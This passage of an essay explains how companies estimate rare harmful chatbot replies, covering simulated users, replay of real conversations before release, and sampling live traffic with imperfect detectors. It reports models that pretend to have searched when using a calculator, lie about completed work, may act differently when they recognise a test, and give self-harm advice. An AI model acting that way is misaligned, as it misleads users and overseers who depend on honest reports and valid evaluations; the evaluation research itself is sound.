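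A very broad test can also have little data on each kind of failure. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,540 conversations with teenagers and adults, nearly as many as Transluce did. These were divided among ten models and 809 measures of good and bad behaviour, so each model had six conversations per measure. Six conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

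### Whether models fail with simulated users as they do with real ones

A simulator can sound human and still give the wrong failure rate. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tested this on 483 sessions in which people had asked an AI agent to handle an airline or retail task. The agent had succeeded in 61% of them. They then had simulators attempt the same tasks with the same agent, and compared the results. For four simulators that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, they found:

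| Simulator | How easily a judge told it from a person (lower is more human) | Gap from the human success rate | Agreement on the type of failure (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, no persona | 0.44 | 9 points | 0.16 |
| PPol | 0.09 | 22 points | 0.17 |
| RealUserSim | 0.24 | 11 points | 0.22 |
| CUE (their own method) | 0.18 | 9 points | 0.24 |

PPol, which writes a persona for each task, was the hardest to tell from a person, but its success rate was the furthest from the real one. The plain simulator was the easiest to spot, but no simulator came closer to the real rate. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a persona can make a simulator sound more human but also make the task harder or the user less cooperative. Personas helped in some cases. With a Google model as the base, CUE's gap from the real rate was 12 points and the plain simulator's was 21.

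The last column is the most worrying for safety testing. For sessions in which the agent failed both the person and the simulator, it measures whether the agent failed them in the same way. The best score was only 0.24. A company that used such a simulator to find and fix failures could spend much of its effort on the wrong ones. However, these were customer service tasks, so the result may not carry over to people in crisis.

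The best evidence from mental health comes from *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025). Most of the researchers work for Ash's developer, so they had access to real Ash conversations. They trained an open model to imitate users on up to 160,000 sessions, then trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At the messages that most raised or lowered the discriminator's confidence that a session was real, they sampled eight alternatives and trained the simulator to make the most convincing ones more likely. They did this three times, with a new discriminator each time.

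To check the simulators, Zhu and colleagues counted more than 35 kinds of problems in the chatbot's messages, such as hallucinations, unclear wording and replies that dismissed the user's feelings. In real conversations, 3.02% of the chatbot's messages had a problem. When general-purpose models played the user, the rate was 0.98% to 2.54%, because those models were unrealistically compliant. With simulators trained on real sessions, it was 3.07% to 3.31%. Testing a chatbot with a general-purpose model as the user could therefore make its problem rate look as low as a third of the real one.

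Zhu and colleagues also checked whether simulation could identify the worse chatbots. Across 14 chatbot versions, the correlation between simulated and real problem rates was 0.53 before training against the discriminator and 0.82 after the second round. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 is wide, roughly 0.51 to 0.94, and 0.82 was the best of several results. The training probably helped, but it is hard to say by how much.

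The simulated users were also less convincing in longer conversations. Two of the discriminators did little better than guessing after one message, at 53% and 54% accuracy, but reached 87% and 90% after 25 messages. Small differences in each message had added up, so a simulator that passes a short test may still be unrealistic in the long conversations where delusions tend to grow.

Both studies checked their simulators against common failures. A simulator that reproduces a 3% rate of mostly mild problems may still be badly wrong about a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. To check that directly, a company would need enough real catastrophes to compare with, and with those it could estimate the rate without a simulator.

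Testers can steer a simulator towards unusual user behaviour. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, argue that standard simulators favour likely, cooperative messages and so rarely reach failures that follow an unusual one. Their method returns to a turning point in a finished conversation, writes three alternative user messages, and continues from the one least like the original. On a set of airline tasks, two full conversations and four of these branches per task exposed failures in 43 tasks, compared with 40 for six full conversations, with about the same amount of computing. This is a modest improvement, but choosing unusual messages makes the failure rate harder to estimate.

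### Transluce's propensity bound

*Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how Transluce also searches for dangerous prompts without waiting for the target model to fail. Transluce trains "investigator" models to write realistic prompts that draw out a specified behaviour. Training rewards success, so when the behaviour is very rare, the investigator almost never succeeds and has nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore samples replies from a separate proposal model and uses them to calculate a lower limit on the target's tendency to behave that way, called the propensity bound. This bound gives the investigator a score that improves gradually, even while actual failures are too rare to observe.

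We can derive a bound of this kind from importance sampling, which estimates a prompt's elicitation probability *P* as the share *r* of the proposal model's replies that are harmful, multiplied by their average weight. If we replace the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which is never larger, the result is a lower bound:

*P ≥ r × (geometric mean of the weights of the harmful replies)*

Suppose *r* is 20%, and half of the harmful replies have a weight of 0.0009 and the other half have a weight of 0.0001. The ordinary average is 0.0005, so the true probability is 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean is 0.0003, so the bound is 6 in 100,000.

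The geometric mean is much less sensitive to a few enormous weights, so the bound is usually more stable than the estimate. The bound also remains valid if the proposal model never produces some of the target's failures, because leaving out failures can only lower it. It can still be slightly too high by chance, because the tester calculates it from a limited sample.

The investigators have found failures that a tester might not think to look for. In Schwettmann's example, one investigator wrote as an anxious, depressed user, and the open model Qwen advised the user to injure themselves as a reminder that they were alive. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which carries Transluce's summary of the work, also lists open models from Meta and DeepSeek as targets.

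A result like this can refute a claim that failures are rare. Suppose the company that runs the chatbot claims a harm rate below 1 in 10 million, and an investigator finds a kind of message to which the model replies harmfully at least 1% of the time. If 1 conversation in 50,000 contains such a message, those conversations alone account for harmful replies in at least 2 of every 10 million conversations, so the claim is false. The calculation needs the 1 in 50,000 figure, which the search can't provide. Schwettmann says these methods show which situations bring out a behaviour but not how likely those situations are in the real world.

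A search that finds nothing doesn't support the claim in the same way. If the highest lower bound it finds is 1 in a billion, the true probability for that prompt could still be 1 in 100. There may also be far worse prompts that the investigator never wrote.

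## Replaying real conversations with a new model before release

A company that already runs a chatbot can test an unreleased model on real conversations instead of invented ones. It takes conversations that people had with the current model, removes the last reply, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI call this method deployment simulation. They tested it on the company's GPT-5 series in 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

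### The five steps

The method starts from prefixes, which are conversations cut off just after one of the user's messages, when the model has to reply.

1. The company picks user messages at random from recent traffic, with an equal chance for each, and keeps the conversation up to that point.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes the next reply to each prefix in a copy of the live system.
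3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. The company adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the instructions for the automated judges, and records the share of replies that they flag. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, the company runs the same judges on the new model's real replies and compares the rates.

The sample has the same mix of users and topics as the traffic it comes from, so the company doesn't have to reweight the results as it would with simulated users. Most safety tests lack the last step, which is checking the forecast against live traffic. After release, the company can find out whether a forecast of 5 harmful replies per 100,000 was wrong, which it can't do for a score of 98% on a set of difficult prompts.

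### How the forecasts compared with the real rates

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the behaviour of each of the last three models from its predecessor's conversations. The 20 categories of behaviour included sexual content, lying about the use of tools and unsafe help with self-harm.

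The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly too, because some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others in every model.

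OpenAI usually tests models on hard prompts taken from real conversations where earlier models behaved badly. Williams and colleagues compared this test with replay on the nine categories that both cover. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%).

Half of the hard prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so they couldn't show a change in either direction. Without extremism, replay was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times out of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times. Replay seems to be good at detecting large changes, but the evidence that it beats hard prompts is weaker than the percentages suggest.

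The researchers also compared replay with the simplest forecast, that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the other 9. A company can't rely on that pattern because it doesn't know before release which rates will change. But a forecast of no change can never predict that a new model will be more dangerous, so replay can be worth doing even if its average error is no smaller.

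The results were poor for the categories closest to a mental health catastrophe. This table gives their rates per 100,000 replies, along with the rates for calculator hacking, the behaviour with the worst result.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
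| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In all four rows, the previous model's rate was a better forecast than replay. Chance could explain the error for self-harm, where the forecast came from only about ten flagged replies, but not the error for emotional reliance, where the forecast was a third of the real rate.

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low. It implied that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled. The forecast came from about three flagged replies among roughly 200,000, whereas the real rate would have produced about 70. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but an error of that size in the self-harm category would be very serious.

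### When OpenAI made the forecasts

OpenAI publicly registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered its main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

The comparison with hard prompts depends on which version of the forecasts is used. The March forecasts beat the hard prompts in 7 of 9 categories, and an average advantage as large as theirs would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The April forecasts won in 8 of 9, and the probability of so large an advantage by chance was 0.6%. The researchers then corrected a mistake in their hard-prompt estimates, which left replay ahead in 6 of 9 categories, with a probability of 4.7%. Williams and colleagues say this last result doesn't count as confirmation because they made the correction after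 seeing the outcomes. Outsiders can follow these changes only because OpenAI registered its forecasts.

GPT-5.4 appears to be the only model for which OpenAI has published both a blind forecast and its result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) made several forecasts, including that 0.056% of replies would break the harassment policy, but warned that the method was experimental and sometimes had significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI then changed the replay system too much to check those forecasts fairly.

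### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live system, or because users send the new model different messages. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes of its own conversations after its release. These replays used the prompts GPT-5.4 had received from users, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate came from the replay environment. Comparing them with GPT-5.4's replays on GPT-5.2's prefixes showed the effect of the change in prompts.

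The two errors multiply. Suppose the forecast is 4 per 100,000, the replay on the model's own conversations gives 6, and the real rate is 12. The change in prompts accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2, so the real rate is 3 times the forecast. If the errors go in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and a forecast can look accurate by luck.

For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replays ran the model through different software from the live service. They have since fixed this.

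Tools are harder to copy because a web search may return different results a month later, and an untested model shouldn't be able to delete real files. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial on its own staff's coding tasks, a judge comparing real and replayed work mistook the replay for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation, when the simulating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

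A company can measure the environment error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as lying about completed work (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026).

OpenAI now bases its predictions of change on two replays, one with the old model and one with the new. If the replay environment halves both models' measured rates of harmful replies, the ratio between them is still right, so comparing the replays is a better way to tell whether the new model is worse. However, the comparison doesn't correct the rate itself, which is what a claim that harmful replies are rare depends on.

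Rates also vary while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that they typically changed more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions and other settings during deployments, so users' behaviour can't explain all of the variation. The finding suggests that a company should replay its most recent conversations, and that the check on GPT-5.4, which covered days 7 to 21 after release, may not describe later months.

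### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the forecast too low. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read the model's finished conversations and classify each as real use or a test. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

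| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor the reply | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The copies identified traditional evaluations mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations they misclassified as tests came mostly from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. Replay avoids the obvious clues because real people wrote the messages.

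Newer models may show awareness of being tested more often, at least in tasks with simulated tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. Because several models had produced the original work, OpenAI puts more weight on another check, in which a judge mistook Astra's replay for real work 42.6% of the time.

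Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in these tasks, and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had written that it might be in a test, the gap was slightly wider, so those tasks probably don't explain Astra's better result. But a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. A replayed chat about suicide may be harder to recognise as a test than a coding task, since the chat usually needs no simulated tools.

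### What is too rare for replay to find

OpenAI says that in its experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If we assume one message per conversation for simplicity, the running service handles 1 billion messages a week, so a failure could happen nearly 5,000 times a week, or 260,000 times a year, and go unmeasured.

Catastrophic replies occur in the service at a rate of 1 in 10 million, which is one-fiftieth of the threshold. A replay of 200,000 conversations would have a 2% chance of containing at least one. If it contained none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 15,000 catastrophic replies a week. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million replays with no catastrophic replies, the same number a direct test would need.

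Measuring a broader category doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect forecast for that category would mostly describe less serious failures. GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, 3.7 per 100,000, would mean 37,000 such replies a week on the running service, 370 times the number of catastrophic replies.

The audit can rule out new kinds of failure only at even higher rates. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI audited about 700,000 real conversations after release. The researchers assumed at most ten new kinds of failure, and that the audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times. On those assumptions, finding nothing new shows with 95% confidence that no new kind occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, which would be 29,000 replies a week on the live service.

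The evidence that the audit works comes from only one case. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running the audit on a replay of that release. This is encouraging because the behaviour was absent from the previous model's conversations, but it was also relatively common, so the case doesn't show that the audit can find rare behaviours.

### Oversampling risky conversations

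Williams and colleagues propose measuring rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations where failure is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. If a classifier could find the service's risky conversations, the company could replay 300,000 of them, about two days' worth, and would see about 30 harmful replies. Multiplying the failure rate in these replays by the share of all conversations that are risky would give the overall rate, with a 95% range of about 67 to 143 harmful replies a week. Uniform sampling would need 300 million replays to be as precise.

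As with simulated users, the conversations that look safe limit how low the upper bound can go. If the company also replayed 1 million conversations that the classifier labelled safe and found no harmful replies, the upper bound for this group would still be 3,000 harmful replies a week. Oversampling can therefore measure failures efficiently in crises that the classifier recognises, but it can't rule out failures in those it misses.

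Nobody seems to have published a replay that does this. Williams and colleagues leave it to future work, and OpenAI still sampled uniformly for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The closest work is their attempt to estimate real rates from results on hard prompts. Testing on hard prompts is an extreme form of oversampling, but nobody knows how much more common these prompts are in the test than in real use, so the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models.

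For self-harm, this method gave an estimate of 4.5 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, which was closer to the real rate of 3.7 than the replay estimate of 5.5. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt, and the method gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4. Fitting a line through three points is a poor substitute for knowing each conversation's probability of being sampled.

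### Long conversations and missing users

Replay tests one reply at a time, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones, so replay can misestimate the rate of harm that builds up gradually. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the old model's conversations reaches a point where the user firmly believes a delusion, but the new model is more agreeable and would bring 3 in 10,000 to that point. If both models then confirm the delusion in 10% of their replies, replay will give a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the new model, when the real rate will be 3 in 100,000.

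OpenAI reports that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments. This is some evidence that one reply is enough to estimate fairly common failures that a judge can recognise in a single message, but it is weaker evidence about delusions or emotional reliance. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also runs long conversations with simulated users, because some problems may emerge only over many turns. In those tests, the judge scores every reply instead of only the last.

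The replayed conversations also leave out many users. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history), business accounts, OpenAI employees, apps built on OpenAI's models, the coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file.

Some of these groups may be safer than average and others more dangerous. For instance, someone who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts might well choose a Temporary Chat. If the excluded traffic were 10% of the total and had five times the harm rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 1.4 times the replay's estimate. Replaying more of the included traffic would not reveal the difference.

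### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of about 1 million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the higher rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

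This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. Replay is most useful for common failures in ordinary chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found much larger errors for behaviours tied to tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the replayed conversations had only one or two user messages, so WildChat is of little use for studying delusions that develop over weeks. People who knew their chats would become public may also have left out their most sensitive problems.

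WildChat is also too small to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. If an outsider replayed all 1 million conversations and found no harmful reply, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures a week on the running service. The outsider could sample many replies to each prefix, but if 1 in 1,000 of the conversations is risky, those replies would cover only about 1,000 risky situations.

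A public collection lets researchers compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes conversations, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. The WildChat results might reflect a general tendency that also influences serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as hallucination and excessive compliance largely determine both rankings. In that case, neither ranking would show which model is least likely to fail catastrophically.

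## Measuring the rate in live traffic with an imperfect detector

After release, a model's own traffic contains the failures that are too rare for replay to find. The service produces 100 harmful replies a week, scattered among a billion conversations, which is too many for people to read. The company needs a detector, usually a classifier or an automated judge, to flag the conversations most likely to contain a harmful reply. It can't report the share of conversations flagged as if it were the failure rate, because most flags for a rare event are mistakes.

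### Why most flags are false alarms

A detector's recall is the share of true events it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are true events.

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate screens 10 million conversations, of which 100 contain the event. It flags 90 of those 100, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore about 0.9%, even though it classifies about 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

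The same detector does much better with common events and much worse with rarer ones.

| Event rate | True events in 10 million | Events flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.009% |

The last row has the running service's harm rate. In a full week, the detector would flag about a million harmless conversations, and reviewers would have to read about 11,000 flags for each harmful reply they found.

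A company can reduce false alarms by flagging only the highest scores, but it will then miss more true events. OpenAI explains in a footnote to its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, much as a very accurate test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Correcting the flagged share

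A company that knows how often its detector errs can try to correct for the errors. Let *θ* be the true rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate. The detector flags a share *r* of the true events and a share *f* of everything else, so the flagged share *a* is

*a = rθ + f(1 − θ)*

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ = (a − f) / (r − f)*

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges. In the example, the detector flags 10,090 of 10 million conversations, or 0.1009%. Subtracting the false alarm rate of 0.1% leaves 0.0009%, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.001%, which is the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

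The correction works well for common failures. If 1% of conversations contained the event and the company assumed a false alarm rate of 0.11% when the real rate was 0.1%, its estimate would be off by only about 1% of the true value. For an event that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, the same mistake would make the estimate negative, and so would assuming 0.101%. Assuming 0.099% would roughly double the estimate. When false alarms greatly outnumber true events, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either can be larger than the difference between them.

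Chance can cause the same problem. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 between samples of 10 million conversations, which is as large as the total number of true events. Even a company that knew the false alarm rate exactly would have nearly a 1 in 5 chance of getting a negative estimate.

Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when using an automated judge to count similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. The judge had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false alarm rate of 3.2%, so any flagged share below 3.2% became an estimate of zero. This does little harm in a study of peer review, but a company that reported zero harmful replies on the same basis would appear to have a perfect record when its detector was simply too inaccurate to measure the rate.

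Measuring the false alarm rate more precisely would help, but it would take more labeling than it saves. People would have to label about 12 million harmless conversations to reduce the error from this source alone to the size of the true rate. If they instead read that many conversations at random and counted the events, they would find about 120 and could estimate the true rate to within about 9% without a detector.

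*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when the correction is more precise than human labels alone. Its formula implies that with 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, human labels alone are more precise for any event rarer than about 1 in 700, even if the judge can label unlimited conversations. The correction doesn't always help with common outcomes either. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though one was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

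Prediction-powered inference, a newer alternative, starts from the rate of events in a random sample of conversations labeled by people. It then adjusts that rate up or down depending on whether the judge flags a larger share of the full traffic than of the sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares this method with Rogan and Gladen's, which becomes unstable when the judge is weak. Neither method works well for very rare events. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no events, so the estimate would usually start from zero.

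The two methods also make different assumptions about the human-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if events are more common in the labelled sample than in the traffic. Rogan and Gladen's correction remains unbiased in that case, provided the detector has the same recall and false alarm rate in both. That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a company tests its detector on novelists' murder scenes and students' questions about suicide statistics, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of them. Most real traffic is about recipes and spreadsheets, which the detector almost never flags by mistake. A correction that used the 2% would subtract far too much and give an estimate of zero.

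### Sampling by detector score

A better design uses the detector only to decide which conversations people read. The company sorts a week's traffic into bands by detector score, has people label a random sample from each band, and multiplies the events found in each band by the number of conversations each reviewed one represents. This again uses the reweighting from importance sampling, with the detector's score determining which conversations to oversample.

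Suppose the service divides its billion conversations into three bands. The high and middle bands together contain the million conversations that the detector flags.

| Detector score | Conversations | Actual harmful replies | Reviewed | Found | Estimated harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 60 | 5,000 | 30 | 60 |
| Middle | 990,000 | 30 | 99,000 | 3 | 30 |
| Low | 999 million | 10 | 100,000 | 0 | 0, with an upper bound of 30,000 |

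The 204,000 reviews would take about 6,800 hours at two minutes each, which is a year's work for three or four people. The reviewers would find 33 harmful replies, whereas the same number of conversations picked at random would have only a 2% chance of containing any. False alarms no longer matter much, because the reviewers read the flagged conversations and discard the mistakes.

The company has good evidence that the flagged conversations contain roughly 90 harmful replies. As with replay, the conversations that look safe limit what it can claim, because this low band could contain up to 30,000 more. The estimate for the band is also very unstable. About 1 audit in 1,000 would include one of the ten hidden failures. Because that conversation would represent 9,990 others, the estimated total would jump from about 90 to about 10,000.

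*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that go to posts that break a policy. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that no post is excluded. A language model labels the selected posts, and each is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. For three policies, using the risk score put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts into a sample of the same size.

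The risk score affects only which posts the system samples, so a bad score should make the estimate less precise without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues checked this in a simulation where 0.5% of posts broke the rules. When they made the score much worse at recognising those posts, the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate.

Sampling can also rely too heavily on the score. In the same simulation, raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violating posts in the sample from 1.9% to 20%. But the confidence interval became 2.9 times wider, because a few violating posts with low scores had very large weights. A chatbot company that sent nearly all its reviewers to the highest-scoring conversations would have the same problem.

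Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential. The simulated rate of 0.5% is 50,000 times the running service's harm rate. For rarer violations, the language model's false alarms become important. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the model has 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, the measured rate will be 90% too high. They recommend correcting for false alarms once these reach about a tenth of the measured rate. The running service could skip the correction only if its judge wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 100 million conversations, so in practice people would have to confirm every event the judge found.

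User complaints can't replace sampling as a way to measure the rate. At Pinterest, rates measured by sampling correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some people don't report content they went looking for. The problem is probably worse for chatbots, because someone whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed has little reason to complain.

### Looking for what the detector missed

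To find out how many harmful replies the detector misses, people have to read conversations that it didn't flag. Showing that fewer than 1 in a million of these contain a harmful reply requires reading about 3 million of them and finding none. At two minutes each, that takes 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work for one person. Even then, the unflagged conversations could contain up to 1,000 harmful replies a week, ten times the service's actual total.

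The reviews also have to be correct. If reviewers miss harmful replies, a larger sample is needed, but labeling harmless conversations as harmful is a bigger problem. If reviewers make that mistake on 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations in the low band, a sample of 100,000 will contain ten such mistakes, which would add about 100,000 false events to the weekly estimate.

A panel can catch many of these errors. On posts that experts had already labelled, Pinterest found that a majority vote of three trained reviewers had a false alarm rate 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. The single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least that share of the harmless posts. Test sets like these contain many borderline cases, so the error rate on ordinary chats would be much lower. A company should still have several people check any event found in the low band, because each such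 event has a large effect on the estimate.

Staffing and privacy limit how many chats people can read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people also read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. An audit of 3 million unflagged chats would expose many more private conversations, nearly all of them harmless. A company could audit only the chats of users who consent, but those users may differ from the rest.

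A second detector can replace some of the human review if it fails on different conversations from the first. For example, Ash's safety classifier missed messages written in a code of shapes and colours, but Stamatis and colleagues report that the conversational model decoded them and gave the user crisis resources.

A company can also use two detectors to estimate how many events both missed, much as biologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones they catch again. If one detector finds 90 events, the other finds 80, and 72 are on both lists, the estimated total is 90 × 80/72, or 100. Together the detectors found 98 different events, so they both missed about two. But the calculation assumes that the detectors' misses are independent. If neither can recognise coded messages, the estimate will leave out every harmful reply to such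 a message.

Outsiders can test a live detector by planting conversations that it should flag. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes a test of the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. If each account was a fair and independent test, the chance of an alert is probably below about 22%.

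OpenAI says the tests were unfair because alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the assessment, says some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations received alerts. The tests show that parents can't count on a prompt warning, but they don't measure the detector's recall, because the detector could have recognised a message even if the system sent no alert.

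### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI has published the best-known estimates of how often distress appears in a general chatbot's traffic. The table gives these figures for ChatGPT and the estimated drop in replies that didn't fully comply with OpenAI's standards after it updated GPT-5.

| Signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in non-compliant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
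| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two user percentages into 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people may be in both groups.

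These figures count people who showed signs of distress, not people the model harmed. Many would have been in distress even if they had never used a chatbot, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The figures could have been the same even if it had answered every message perfectly. They estimate how common risky contexts are, which is only the first of the three factors that determine the rate of harmful outcomes.

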